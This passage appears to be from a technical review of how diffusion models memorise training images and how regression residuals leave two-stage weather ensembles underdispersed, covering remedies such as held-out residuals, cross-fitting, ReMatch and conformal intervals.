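Urfin and colleagues found the same two groups among the modes of the neural tangent kernel (NTK). They made m fixed noisy copies of each of n training images, so the Gram matrix K has nm rows. If m is 1, this is ordinary regression with independent noise on each example. As m grows, the exact minimiser approaches the empirical score.

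Counting the noisy inputs that contribute to a pattern gives the speed at which the network learns it. Let n be the number of images, m the number of noisy copies of each, and d the number of pixels. All nm inputs contribute to a pattern that the images share, such as the usual arrangement of light and dark in a face. These contributions are spread over d directions, so the eigenvalues are of order nm/d. Only an image's own m copies contribute to a pattern specific to that image, so the pattern's eigenvalue is of order m. The training error is an average over all nm inputs, which divides every learning speed by nm. The network therefore learns the shared patterns in a time that doesn't depend on n, and the specific ones take about n/d times as long.

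This also explains the full-batch result. In a full batch, each image appears at every step but contributes only 1/n of the gradient, so a pattern found only in that image takes n times as many steps to learn.

The small-eigenvalue modes distinguish noisy copies of the same image. To fit them, the function must follow the displacement of each noisy input from its clean image, so it has to vary rapidly around that image. With only one copy of each image there are no such differences, and the second group of eigenvalues disappears. Urfin and colleagues calculate that with repeated noising (m above 1), a fully trained model keeps a systematic error that more images don't reduce, whereas stopping at the best time makes this error vanish as n/d grows. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that overfitting is benign with one noisy copy of each image and increasingly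 harmful with more.

The predicted ratio between the two times is n/d, and d is 1,024 for the CelebA U-Nets. Their measured ratio was about n/330. The theory leaves constant factors open, so the comparison is rough, but a smaller effective d is plausible because faces vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels.

Urfin and colleagues then tested whether removing the small-eigenvalue modes would prevent memorisation. They computed the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network on up to 3,072 CelebA images, with eight noisy copies of each, and made predictions using only the r modes with the largest eigenvalues. Choosing r is roughly equivalent to choosing a stopping time. Generated images became face-like at about the same r for every dataset, but the r at which copying began was proportional to n. Training error fell steadily as r increased, while test error had a clear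 minimum near r = n for the larger datasets. They also started generation from the pure noise paired with each training photograph. With 3,072 images and an intermediate r, this produced new faces that differed from the paired photographs in gender, hairstyle or accessories, whereas using all 24,576 modes reproduced the photographs.

The first group contained about n eigenvalues instead of the predicted d, which Urfin and colleagues suspect is due to the strong correlations in natural images. The spectrum still split into two groups as predicted, even in an ordinary U-Net whose kernel changed during training. When they trained this network on 256 images with eight noisy copies of each, the gap between the groups stayed near the 256th eigenvalue while the share of generated images that copied training images rose from 0 to 86%.

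They also trained the U-Net with a penalty on large weights, setting its strength to the 256th eigenvalue and recomputing it as the kernel changed. A penalty of that size mainly damps the modes with smaller eigenvalues. Over 10,000 steps, no generated image was a copy, compared with about half without the penalty, and the test error stayed near its best value. This is the strongest evidence that the small-eigenvalue modes cause the copying, because the intervention targeted them. But it comes from one small dataset, and a penalty also restrains the network in ways that a fixed-kernel calculation doesn't capture.

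### Overfitting without copying

A diffusion model can overfit without reproducing its training examples. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026) worked out the whole course of training for a fixed kernel in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*. They assumed unlimited noisy copies of each training example and a number of examples, n, comparable to the data dimension, d. They found three phases, which occur on very different timescales.

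In the first phase, the model learns the main directions in which the data vary, and the test error reaches its minimum. In the second, the training error falls to nearly zero because the learned function develops a narrow bump around each training image. Away from the bumps, the model loses the structure it had learned and treats any input as pure noise. It still doesn't generate copies of the training images, because the path from noise to image almost never enters a bump. Copying begins only in the third phase, after a time that grows faster than any power of d.

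The test error in the second phase is approximately the average variance of the data multiplied by ρ²/σ². At the noise level that Bonnaire and colleagues monitored, and for pixels with variance 1, this is about 50. In the third phase it roughly doubles, to about 99. A model that always predicted zero noise would have a test error of 1, so the overfitted model does far worse than that on test data, even though its training error is close to zero.

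When n is comparable to d, these kernel models can generate only normally distributed data, so they could not produce a convincing face. The gap between overfitting and copying may be much wider in them than in a U-Net. The U-Nets also started copying some time after they started overfitting, but both times were proportional to n.

*Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (2026) proves that, for any architecture, training and test error cannot both be small unless the number of examples grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. At low noise, predicting the noise z exactly means recovering the clean image exactly. This is possible when the candidates are a few thousand known images, but not for a new image whose fine detail resembles noise. In ordinary regression, by contrast, a model can overfit and still have low test error.

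### Other reasons not to memorise

Three explanations compete with slow learning. The first is architecture, because the weights in the empirical score depend on distances between whole images, which may be hard for a convolutional network to compute with local filters. The second is capacity, since a network with too few parameters cannot represent a separate bump for every training image. The third is the step size of gradient descent. Bonnaire and colleagues cite work by Wu, Marion and others in which a large learning rate keeps a network from converging to the empirical score.

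Bonnaire and colleagues object that networks still change from copying to generalising with more data when all of these factors are present, so the core mechanism must lie elsewhere. A stronger argument is that their own networks copied when trained for long enough on the smaller datasets, so architecture, capacity and step size had not prevented it. Nor do these factors obviously explain why copying should start at a training time proportional to the dataset size n.

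It is less clear what prevents memorisation on large datasets. In the simplified two-layer model, the network cannot memorise, however long it trains, once the dataset contains more numbers than the network has trainable weights. By the same count, a U-Net with 4 million parameters would reach this limit at about 3,900 faces of 1,024 pixels each, though this figure is only suggestive because U-Nets are very different from the two-layer model. Limited capacity might partly explain why the training and test errors were still close after 11 million steps with 32,768 faces. Bonnaire and colleagues expect capacity to replace training time as the main protection against memorisation when the dataset is large enough.

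### Bias before the test error turns

Garnier-Brun and colleagues show that stopping training at the lowest test error doesn't entirely avoid memorisation, even if a network generalises first and memorises later. They trained U-Nets on separate sets of 1,024 CelebA faces and generated images with each network, starting from identical noise. If two networks have learned only what faces have in common, their images should match. The images became more alike early in training, but began to diverge well before the test error reached its minimum.

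Around that minimum, the two networks could turn the same noise into clearly different faces, some of which shared features with a face in their own training set. The usual copying test, with its threshold of one third, flagged fewer than one image in a thousand at any point. The bias also appeared in the networks' predictions. Early on, two networks disagreed as much on noisy training images as on noisy new ones, but after the divergence began, the amount of disagreement differed between the two sets.

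To find out why, Garnier-Brun and colleagues used artificial sequences of 16 symbols with a known, tree-like structure, for which they could compute the best possible prediction. A transformer learned the short-range regularities first, and networks trained on different data learned the same ones. When it reached regularities that it had too little data to determine, it learned an approximation that depended on the particular examples it was trained on. This approximation still improved its predictions, so the test error kept falling. This biased phase was wider with 5,000 sequences than with 12,000, and negligible with 70,000.

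They also split the loss into two parts. The first compares the network with the best possible prediction, and the second averages zero on new data but can become negative on training data. Both parts were already falling on the training data before the test error reached its minimum, so the drop in training error came partly from learning and partly from memorisation.

The linear theory of early stopping predicts this. Optimism is above zero from the first step, and in the hundred-point example it was already 0.13 at the best stopping time. The remaining bias hardly matters to someone who wants good images, but it matters much more if the training images are medical scans.

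### Without a test set

The training error alone does not show when a diffusion model starts to memorise. Training adds fresh noise each time, so every noisy input is new and the error can look like an error on unseen data. But the clean image under the noise has already been used in training. For the deep image prior, a second noisy copy of the same photograph was enough to choose a stopping time, because the only risk was that the network would fit the noise. That method doesn't work for memorisation in diffusion models, where the network fits the clean training images themselves and changing the noise does not reveal it.

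The same problem affects generalised cross-validation and leave-one-out. The nm noisy inputs form n clusters, so counting them as nm independent examples would understate the error on new images. A leave-one-out estimate would have to remove an image together with all its noisy copies.

The training error can reveal overfitting but cannot rule it out. If it is close to zero at low noise levels, the test error must be large, by the theorem that rules out benign overfitting. Morozov's discrepancy principle would give a sharper rule, but it requires the lowest error that any model could achieve on new images, and nobody knows that value for photographs.

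The best option is usually to hold out some images temporarily. Memorisation starts at a time proportional to the size of the dataset, so one could find the starting time on a subset and scale it up. Someone with 2,000 images might train on 500 and test on the other 1,500. If the training and test errors diverge at step 100,000, they should diverge at about step 400,000 in a run on all 2,000 images with the same network, batch size and step size. This rule has been established mostly for small greyscale faces, so it would be sensible to stop well before the predicted step.

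Such a check should look at each noise level separately, because an average over all levels could hide a gap between training and test errors. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) compared these errors across noise levels on CIFAR-10 and found that intermediate levels were the most prone to memorisation. Urfin and colleagues describe memorisation as a low-noise phenomenon, but the disagreement may be partly about what counts as low. The CIFAR-10 study covered noise from 0.002 to 80, and the "low" level in the CelebA experiments, about 0.14 relative to the image, is not near the bottom of that range.

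Two other checks need no test set. The first is to search the training set for near-copies of generated images, but the test error has probably been rising for some time before this finds any. The second, used by Garnier-Brun and colleagues, is to train two networks on separate halves of the data and compare the images they generate from the same noise. This detects memorisation earlier, but each network has only half of the data, so with a small dataset the networks also memorise sooner.

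Urfin and colleagues' penalty also requires only the training images, since its strength comes from the eigenvalues of their Gram matrix. With 256 images and eight noisy copies of each, the matrix had 2,048 rows, and they periodically recomputed its eigenvalues at every noise level during training. The computation grows quickly with the number of images, so the method is most practical for small datasets, where it is also most needed.

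## 2023 to 2026: models built on another model's training residuals

Some systems train one network to predict the average outcome and a second to generate the residuals, which are the training targets minus the first network's predictions. This design is common in weather forecasting. If the first network's residuals are smaller on its training data than on new examples, the second network learns to generate residuals that are too small, and the system's forecasts are overconfident.

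### Predicting the mean, then the rest

Weather forecasters run an ensemble, a set of different forecasts, to estimate the range of possible outcomes. A network trained on squared error can't supply an ensemble because it predicts the average of those outcomes. If a storm could end up in either of two places, the network predicts a weak, blurred storm across both.

Mardani, Brenowitz and colleagues (2023), in *Residual Corrective Diffusion Modeling for Km-scale Atmospheric Downscaling*, faced this problem in downscaling, or turning a coarse weather map into a detailed one. Their coarse maps came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather at about 25 km resolution. Their targets were 2 km maps of the area around Taiwan from a physics-based regional weather model. They first tried to generate the detailed maps directly with a diffusion model, but it learned slowly and produced incoherent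 maps.

They then split the task between two models. A regression network μ predicts the average detailed map for a coarse map x. A diffusion model, the generator, learns the distribution of the residual r = y − μ(x), where y is the true detailed map. Adding a residual drawn from the generator to μ(x) gives one member of the ensemble, and each new draw gives another.

The variance of the targets is the sum of a part that can be predicted from x and a part that can't. If μ(x) is the true average target for each x, subtracting it removes the predictable part, and the generator only has to learn the rest. This helps most when the predictable part is large, as with typhoons, because the coarse map already shows that a typhoon is there.

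Mardani and colleagues trained their two-stage model on data from 2018 to 2020 and tested it on 205 randomly chosen times from 2021, where it did better than the regression network alone. They used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole ensemble with the outcome and equals the absolute error when there is only one forecast. For radar reflectivity, a measure of rainfall, the two-stage model scored 1.90 and the regression network 2.51. The generator also restored much of the fine-scale variation that the regression network had smoothed away.

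But the 32-member ensembles were underdispersed for most of the four predicted quantities. The true value often fell outside the range of all 32 members, which should happen only about 6% of the time. Mardani and colleagues called better calibration "a logical area for future development".

The variance argument assumes that μ(x) is the true average. Three years of hourly maps give a network about 26,000 training examples but far fewer separate weather systems, since most last for days. If the network memorises part of the unpredictable variation in those maps, its training residuals will contain too little of that variation.

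### The spread-skill ratio

The usual measure of dispersion is the spread-skill ratio (SSR), which is an ensemble's spread divided by its skill, both calculated over many forecasts. Spread is the standard deviation of the members around their mean, and skill is the root-mean-square error of that mean, so a lower skill is better. In a well-calibrated ensemble, the true outcome behaves like one more member, so it lies about as far from the ensemble mean as the members do, and the ratio is 1. Underdispersed ensembles have a ratio below 1.

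Kim, Dean and Soma (2026), in *Mind the Residual Gap*, worked out the ratio for two-stage models. Each ensemble member is μ(x) plus a generated residual. For a given input, μ(x) is the same in every member, so all of the spread comes from the generator. In the simplest case, the generator reproduces the training residuals perfectly and they average zero for every input. The squared spread is then the average squared training residual, which Kim and colleagues call the residual energy and write as M_in. Because the generated residuals average zero, the ensemble mean is μ(x) itself. Its squared error on new data is the average squared out-of-sample residual, M_out. Therefore

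SSR = √(M_in/M_out).

M_in is the regression network's training error and M_out is its out-of-sample error, so the ensemble is underdispersed whenever the network's optimism is positive. In the extreme case, the regression network interpolates its training data and every training residual is zero. The generator then learns to add nothing, and all ensemble members are identical.

Kim and colleagues also give a short proof that M_in can't exceed M_out on average. It compares the fitted network with a second network, fitted in the same way to another training set from the same source. On the first training set, the first network does at least as well as the second, because it has the lowest error there of any network considered. The second network wasn't trained on that set, so its average error there is its out-of-sample error. The two networks have the same out-of-sample error on average because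 they are fitted in the same way. The proof covers nonlinear networks and doesn't rely on any difference between the training data and new data, but it assumes that training reaches the exact minimum.

The size of the effect can be calculated for least squares. With 100 examples, normally distributed inputs and a noise variance of 1, a model with 20 coefficients has a training error of 0.80 and an out-of-sample error of 1.25. A generator trained on its residuals would have a spread-skill ratio (SSR) of 0.80. The SSR falls to 0.50 with 50 coefficients and to 0.10 with 90. At an SSR of 0.50, a range intended to contain the truth 90% of the time contains it only about 59% of the time if the errors are normally distributed.

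The generator may also learn a systematic correction, so that its residuals don't average to zero. If m̂ is its average correction for an input, m is the correction that new data require, and M̂ is the energy of the generated residuals, then the ensemble is underdispersed exactly when the average of m̂ · (m − m̂) is at most half of M_out − M̂. Setting m̂ to zero gives the simple formula. The ensemble is also underdispersed when the correction is exactly right but the generated residuals are too small.

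The formula for the simplest case assumes that the generator pools the residuals of similar inputs. In practice, each input usually occurs once in the training set, so it has only one residual. A generator that fitted this data exactly would always return that residual, with no spread. Overfitting in the generator is therefore a separate cause of underdispersion, and comparing M_in with M_out can't detect it.

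### ArchesWeatherGen

Couairon, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *ArchesWeather & ArchesWeatherGen*, found the problem in a global weather model. The model forecasts 24 hours ahead on a 1.5-degree grid, and makes longer forecasts by feeding its output back in. The average of four networks, each with 84 million parameters, predicts the mean. The generator is a smaller network that uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. The four networks were fitted to ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018, and the test year was 2020.

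To look for overfitting, Couairon and colleagues plotted the error for each year separately. The error fell over the training period, which they attribute to sparser observations in the early decades. Because recent years are easier to predict, comparing the test year, 2020, with the average training year could have hidden some overfitting. They compared it with 2018 instead, the last training year, and found that the test error was higher. They put the overall difference between test and training error at a few percent. It was largest for geopotential, a smooth field that describes the height of pressure surfaces.

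They used two remedies. After training the generator for 200,000 steps on residuals from 1979 to 2018, they trained it for another 60,000 on residuals from 2019, a year the four networks had not seen. They also multiplied the generator's starting noise by 1.05, which roughly matches the percentage of overfitting.

| Version | Spread-skill ratio at 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Older type of diffusion model | 0.68 |
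| Flow matching | 0.85 |
| Flow matching, with further training on 2019 residuals | 0.90 |
| The same, with starting noise scaled by 1.05 | 0.96 |

Overfitting of the mean prediction seems to explain only part of the shortfall. By the simple formula, a 5% higher error on new data should give an SSR of about 1/1.05, or 0.95, but the SSR was 0.85 before either remedy. The rest probably came from the generator, since the older type of diffusion model did even worse. The best setting for the starting noise may also have partly compensated for the generator's shortfall.

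The 2019 residuals improved every ensemble score, while the noise scaling improved only the spread. Couairon and colleagues also tried multiplying the generated residuals by a constant. This corrected the SSR but worsened the CRPS, as they expected, because large residuals have a different distribution from small ones scaled up. *Evaluating Skill and Stability of ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen under Multi-Decadal Climate Simulations* (2026) describes a version retrained on daily averages that omits the noise scaling because it did not improve diversity across all variables.

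Holding out 2019 removed little training data, because 40 other years remained. The *Science Advances* version of *ArchesWeatherGen* (Couairon, Singh and colleagues, 2026) leaves open how best to divide the data. Holding out more years would give the generator more realistic residuals, but the networks that predict the mean would have less training data and be less accurate.

### A gap of nearly eight times

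Kim and colleagues found a much larger gap with only a few years of data. They downscaled winds in the lower stratosphere over a region of the northeastern United States, from ERA5 to the 3 km maps of HRRR, an American weather forecasting system. The residual energy was 0.55 on the training data and 4.29 out of sample, nearly eight times as much. The formula gives an SSR of √(0.55/4.29), or 0.36. The two-stage design of Mardani and colleagues had a measured SSR of 0.32 on this task.

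Their remedy, ReMatch, changes the residuals the generator trains on. They fit the regression network to one part of the data and calculate its residuals on that part and on a held-out calibration set. They compress each residual map to 100 numbers and each coarse input map to 30. They then pair training residuals with calibration residuals using optimal transport, which matches two collections with the smallest total mismatch. Here the mismatch is small when both the residuals and the weather situations are similar. They replace each training residual with a weighted average of three calibration residuals, and adjust the predicted mean for that example so that the two still add up to the true map. The generator trains on these adjusted examples together with the calibration examples.

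The adjustment raised the residual energy from 0.55 to 2.19, about half of the target. Averaging is probably one reason the energy didn't rise further. Three unrelated residuals of equal energy partly cancel, so their average has a third of that energy.

The table compares the results for the test year, with ensembles of 12 members.

| Method | Error of the ensemble mean | Spread-skill ratio | CRPS |
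|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model, ordinary training residuals | 1.83 | 0.32 | 1.29 |
| Diffusion model alone, no regression network | 1.86 | 0.64 | 1.19 |
| Two-stage model, generator trained further on held-out residuals | 2.02 | 0.65 | 1.14 |
| Two-stage model with a predicted error size as extra input | 1.86 | 0.87 | 1.15 |
| ReMatch, same type of regression network | 1.81 | 0.63 | 1.16 |
| ReMatch, SwinIR regression network | 1.72 | 0.72 | 1.10 |

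ReMatch roughly doubled the SSR, but training the generator further on held-out residuals, as ArchesWeatherGen does, raised it by the same amount and gave a slightly better CRPS. ReMatch gave a more accurate ensemble mean. The highest SSR, 0.87, came from a method that trains a separate network on the calibration data to predict the size of the regression network's error, and gives this prediction to the generator.

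### Overfitting or a different year

The gap between 0.55 and 4.29 may not all be overfitting. Kim and colleagues split the data by year. Methods without a calibration set trained on 2018 to 2020, while methods with one trained on 2018 and 2019 and used 2020 for calibration. All were tested on 2021. They don't specify whether the 4.29 comes from 2020 or 2021, but either way the out-of-sample data are later than the training data. If the relation between ERA5 and HRRR changed over those years, the residuals would grow even if the network had memorised nothing. Such a change is possible because HRRR is a working forecasting system that its operators can revise.

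Part of their evidence points towards overfitting. The distribution of the regression network's predictions differed by 0.06 on a normalised scale between the two sets of data, while the distribution of its residuals differed by 0.94. The winds themselves had therefore changed little. However, a change in how HRRR relates to ERA5 would also leave the predictions alike and make the residuals larger, so this comparison can't rule out a shift.

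Kim and colleagues trained the regression network on 8 million maps, counting repeats, so it saw each hour of data roughly 300 to 450 times and had plenty of opportunity to memorise. They stopped training the SwinIR network after 100,000 maps, about four to six passes, because its validation error had levelled off. SwinIR had an error of 1.76, against 1.85 for the other network. The two differ in architecture and loss function, so the comparison doesn't isolate training time, but early stopping is an obvious thing to try before more elaborate remedies. It would shrink the gap without closing it, since in the linear theory optimism is above zero even at the best stopping time.

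Training the generator on residuals from 2020 gave an SSR of only 0.65 for 2021. If overfitting were the only problem, those residuals would have had the right size for 2021, and the SSR should have been close to 1. The diffusion model without a regression network, which does not train on residuals, reached about the same value. This suggests that something in the generators themselves makes them underdispersed, that 2021 differs from the earlier years, or both.

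One could separate overfitting from the shift between the training years and the later year by holding out whole weeks scattered through the training years, discarding a few days on either side of each, and comparing the residual energy on the training weeks, the held-out weeks and the later year. The increase from the training weeks to the held-out weeks would measure overfitting, and the further increase in the later year would measure the shift. Holding out random hours wouldn't work, because consecutive maps are nearly the same.

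Kim and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on simulated turbulence, corrupting the coarse inputs at four levels of severity and leaving the detailed targets unchanged. As the corruption increased, the ordinary two-stage model became less accurate and more underdispersed, and ReMatch helped more. A corrupted input predicts less of the target, which leaves more unpredictable variation for a network to memorise. The corruption is artificial, but the experiment involves no change of year, so it is better evidence that fitting alone can cause underdispersion.

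### Avoiding a fitted first stage

*Downscaling weather forecasts from Low- to High-Resolution with Diffusion Models* (Dumont Le Brazidec, Lang and colleagues, 2025) uses interpolation as the first stage, which can't overfit because it has no parameters to fit. The model, developed at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), turns global forecasts at 100 km resolution into forecasts at 30 km. The first stage interpolates the coarse map onto the fine grid, and the residual is the difference between the true fine map and the interpolated one. Interpolation works the same way on old and new maps, so training and test residuals differ only if the weather or the forecasting system changes. Dumont Le Brazidec and colleagues chose it because residuals from a fitted model "can differ from those in training".

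The drawback is that the generator must also learn the predictable part of the fine detail and any large-scale disagreement between the two sources. To limit that disagreement, Dumont Le Brazidec and colleagues used pairs of forecasts from ECMWF's system that started from the same initial conditions. They kept only the first 72 hours, because the two forecasts drift apart after that. They had 20,160 pairs, covering 20 years.

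The resulting ensemble had somewhat more spread than the physics-based ensemble used as the target, whereas the other models were underdispersed. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the SSRs above compare spread with a model's own errors rather than with another ensemble's spread. The paper partly attributes the extra spread to the physics-based ensemble getting its spread from deliberate perturbations that the training data don't include.

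In the data that Kim and colleagues used, interpolation would leave larger residuals than the regression network did. Interpolated ERA5 winds typically differed from HRRR winds by 2.0 to 6.2, depending on the height and wind direction, while the regression network's overall error was 1.85. But their diffusion model without a regression network was almost as accurate as the two-stage model and much better calibrated, so the regression stage helped little.

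*China Regional 3km Downscaling Based on Residual Corrective Diffusion Model* (2025) describes a system that also subtracts an interpolated map but then, to speed up training, fits a regression network to the difference. A diffusion model corrects that network's predictions, so it is still trained on a fitted model's residuals.

### Held-out residuals and cross-fitting

The problem also occurs outside weather modelling, and statisticians have general remedies for it. All of them calculate each example's residual with a model that was not fitted to that example. They differ in how many examples they withhold from fitting and how many times they refit the model.

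The simplest way to get residuals from a model that never saw the examples is a held-out split, which fits the mean model to part of the data and trains the generator only on the residuals from the rest. Cross-fitting uses every example for both purposes. It divides the data into, say, five parts, or folds, fits the mean model to four of them, calculates the residuals on the fifth, and repeats this until every fold has been held out. A final fit to the full dataset provides the mean for new predictions. Leave-one-out is the extreme case, with as many folds as examples.

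The table shows the results of applying these methods to the least-squares example with 100 training examples, 20 coefficients and a noise variance of 1, assuming the generator reproduces the residuals perfectly.

| Source of residuals | Number of residuals | Their energy | Out-of-sample error of the mean model | Spread-skill ratio | Fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training residuals | 100 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 1 |
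| Held-out fifth | 20 | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Five-fold cross-fitting | 100 | 1.34 | 1.25 | 1.03 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out | 100 | 1.26 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 101 |

The held-out split has the correct ratio, but the mean model's error is 7% higher because it trains on only 80 examples. The generator also has only 20 residuals, and a variance estimated from 20 normally distributed residuals is typically off by about a third. Twenty examples are far too few to train a generator of whole maps, since a diffusion model would soon start to copy them. This is why ArchesWeatherGen's generator trains first on plentiful residuals that are too small, and only then on the held-out ones.

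ReMatch also needs a reasonably large held-out set. In the turbulence experiment, Kim and colleagues varied the ratio of training to calibration examples from 1:1 to 100:1. More calibration data generally improved the SSR without much effect on accuracy. At 100:1, only about 60 of the 6,064 examples were left for calibration, and the SSR dropped sharply because the adjusted residuals clustered around the few available ones.

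Cross-fitting gives slightly too much spread, because the models that produce the residuals are trained on fewer examples than the final model. With two folds instead of five, the SSR in the least-squares example would be 1.16. The larger drawback is the extra computing time. The four networks that predict the mean in ArchesWeatherGen took 36 days to train on one V100 GPU, so five-fold cross-fitting would add about 180 days to a project that took 45 days in total.

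Such a system already trains four networks, so it could withhold a different quarter of the years from each. Every year would then have residuals from a network that had not seen it, without any extra training. But these residuals would be somewhat too large, because a single network's error is larger than that of the average of four (by about 7% for geopotential at 24 hours). Each network would also have only 30 years of training data.

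For ridge regression, including kernel ridge regression, leave-one-out residuals take almost no extra computation, because they can be calculated exactly from the training residuals of a single fit. This would suit a small dataset for which ridge regression is an adequate mean model.

### Conformal intervals

When the user needs only a range for each prediction, not a set of complete maps, split conformal prediction provides that range with a coverage guarantee that holds for any model. The method fits the model to part of the data, calculates the absolute residuals on m held-out examples, and sorts them from smallest to largest. A 90% range extends above and below each new prediction by the residual in position 0.9(m + 1), rounded up.

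The guarantee holds because, if the new example comes from the same source as the held-out ones, its absolute residual is equally likely to fall anywhere in their sorted order. With 20 held-out examples, the chosen residual is the 19th smallest, and the new one is no larger than this with a probability of at least 19/21, or about 90.5%. This is true even if the model is badly overfitted, but the held-out residuals are then large and the range is wide.

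The method needs at least 9 held-out examples for a 90% range and at least 99 for a 99% range, because with fewer the required position is beyond the end of the list. The guarantee is also an average over possible held-out sets, and the actual coverage for a particular set typically varies by about 6 percentage points with 20 examples and about 1 point with 1,000.

The basic version gives every prediction a range of the same width, in calm weather and in storms. Dividing each residual by the spread of an existing ensemble makes the width vary with that spread, in effect multiplying the spread by a constant. That would correct the coverage of an underdispersed two-stage model. It wouldn't make the individual members more realistic, as Couairon and colleagues found when they multiplied the generated residuals by a constant.

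The jackknife+ does not require setting any examples aside. For each of the n training examples, it fits a model without that example and records Rᵢ, the model's absolute error on example i. At a new input, each of the n models makes a prediction, and subtracting and adding its Rᵢ gives a lower and an upper limit. The lower end of a 90% range is roughly the value that 10% of the lower limits fall below, and the upper end is roughly the value that 10% of the upper limits exceed. Using the predictions of all n models, rather than only that of the model fitted to all the examples, makes the range more reliable when leaving out one example changes the model a lot, which is common when there are few examples for each parameter.

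The guarantee is weaker than for split conformal prediction. A nominal 90% range is guaranteed an average coverage of at least 80%, though coverage is usually close to 90% in practice. The method also requires fitting n models and keeping them all to make predictions, which is easy for a regression on 100 examples but infeasible for a weather model. A version with folds needs only one fit per fold, but its residuals come from models trained on less data, so the ranges are a little wider.

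These methods assume that new examples come from the same source as the old ones, so none of them corrects for change over time. Cross-fitting over random or even blockwise splits of 2018 to 2020 would remove the effect of overfitting but would not prepare a generator for 2021 if that year differed from the earlier ones. Holding out the most recent year, as Couairon and colleagues did with 2019 and Kim and colleagues with 2020, accounts for both overfitting and any changes up to that year, but it keeps the newest data out of the mean model.

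## 2025 and 2026: overfitting at large scales and the limits of the frequency account

In most of the experiments so far, the high-frequency part of a pattern was the part that networks learned late and memorised. ArchesWeatherGen was an exception, because its gap between training and test error was largest for geopotential, a smooth field. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found clearer cases where a network memorises coarse structure, or where an error that seems to grow with frequency has another cause.

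### Memorising the largest scales

Weather forecasts start from a map of the current atmosphere. Forecasting centres make this map by data assimilation, which combines millions of scattered observations with a recent forecast. In *HealDA*, Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) trained a network to produce the map from observations alone. The network takes in 24 hours of measurements from satellites, balloons, aircraft and surface stations, about 10 million numbers in all, and outputs a global map at a resolution of about 100 km. They trained it to match ERA5 maps from 2000 to 2021 and tested it on 2022. The main part of the network has 330 million parameters, and training passed over the data about 333 times.

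Gupta and colleagues split the error by spatial frequency and compared 2021, a training year, with 2022. The gap between training and test error was widest at the largest scales, so HealDA's training residuals were a better guide to its errors in fine detail than to its errors in the broad pattern. Around wavenumber 20, where features are about 1,000 km across, the test error was larger than the difference between ERA5 and the maps from which ECMWF starts its forecasts. Above wavenumber 150, the test error was smaller than that difference for every variable except geopotential, because the network had smoothed the fine detail away.

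They think the cause is a shortage of independent examples. Twenty years contain only about 7,300 days, and each day gives one arrangement of global weather. Large patterns often last for several days, so the number of independent arrangements is probably smaller. A network that forecasts six hours ahead has far more examples to learn from. The weather systems that matter most for forecast errors move at around 50 metres per second, so in six hours a place is affected mainly by what lies within about 1,000 km of it. Each 1,000 by 1,000 km square is therefore roughly a separate example, and the Earth's surface contains about 510 of them, which makes 3.7 million examples in 20 years. Tropical and polar weather differ, so these are not all examples of the same thing, but there are still far more than 7,300.

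Gupta and colleagues call this explanation likely but did not test it. It fits some other evidence. Networks that forecast one short step at a time overfit less, and their worst overfitting is in slowly changing regions such as the ocean and the stratosphere, where successive examples are nearly the same. Gupta and colleagues also cite ACE, a network that imitates a climate model, which overfitted clearly on 10 simulated years and much less on 100. However, when they gave HealDA a previous forecast as an extra input, which should leave less of the global pattern to work out, the maps improved by only about 10%.

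Part of the gap may also come from the choice of years. In 2022, data from some satellite instruments were missing for weeks at a time. During these outages, the error rose by 5 to 10% for most variables and by more for geopotential.

HealDA shows that a network can memorise a coarse spatial pattern, but it gives little evidence about function frequency, which is how quickly the output changes with the input. A global pattern could depend on the observations in a very irregular way, and memorising 7,300 separate arrangements probably requires that. HealDA's error spectra can't show whether the dependence is irregular, because they describe only the output maps.

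### Five training patches in Paris

A smaller study makes it easier to see which patterns a dataset repeats. Blunn, Bull Green and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Transferability of Machine Learning Downscaling Under Varying Surface and Orographic Conditions*, trained a network to turn temperature maps from a 2.2 km weather model into 300 m maps of the Paris region. They divided the region into 25 patches, each 24 km across, and tested the network on five patches left out of training. They varied the number of training patches but always used 10,674 training maps.

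With a single training patch, the network's error in detail finer than 2.2 km was already 13.6% lower than that of the 2.2 km model. Its error at coarser scales was higher, so overall it made the forecast slightly worse. The network had learned how much warmer or colder its one patch was than the 2.2 km model predicted, and applied that offset everywhere. A second training patch cut the typical offset from 0.078 to 0.033 °C. The fine-scale error stopped improving at about three patches and the coarse-scale error at about five.

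One patch contains thousands of slopes and street edges but only one average offset. More maps of that patch would cover more weather conditions but no new locations.

Networks can memorise fine detail too. Blunn and colleagues also trained a network on one patch without maps of the hills, buildings and water. It then reproduced the course of the Seine from its training patch in its output for the other patches. The river was always at the same position in the training data, and without a map of the water the network could only use position to locate it.

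### Error that stays the same while the signal shrinks

*The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning* (Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay, 2026) shows that relative error can rise steeply with frequency even when a network learns every high frequency at the same speed. Researchers often see this steep rise and usually take it as evidence that the network learns high frequencies slowly.

They studied operator learning, in which a network's input and output are both whole functions. They used the one-dimensional Poisson equation, −u″ = f, with u fixed at zero at both ends. The function f, called the forcing, is like the load along a stretched string, and u is like the string's displacement. If the load is the wave sin(πkx), the displacement is the same wave divided by (πk)², so fine structure in the load barely shows in the displacement. They represented both functions by their values at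 128 points.

They generated the training forcings at random in two ways. Smooth forcing gives the wave with wavenumber k a variance of 1/k⁴, so most forcings are dominated by a few slow waves. White forcing gives every wave the same variance.

The simplest model multiplies the forcing by a matrix M, and the correct M is known. Let Δ be the difference between M and the correct matrix, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the forcings. With very small steps of gradient descent,

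dΔ/dt = −ΔΣ,

so the part of Δ that acts on wave k shrinks as e^(−σₖ²t), where σₖ² is the variance of that wave in the forcings. Under white forcing, all wavenumbers are learned at the same speed. Under smooth forcing, wavenumber 10 takes 10,000 times as long as wavenumber 1, simply because the data hardly ever contain it. The Poisson equation itself has no influence on these speeds, even though it damps high wavenumbers. The k² rule for inputs on a circle, by contrast, came from the network.

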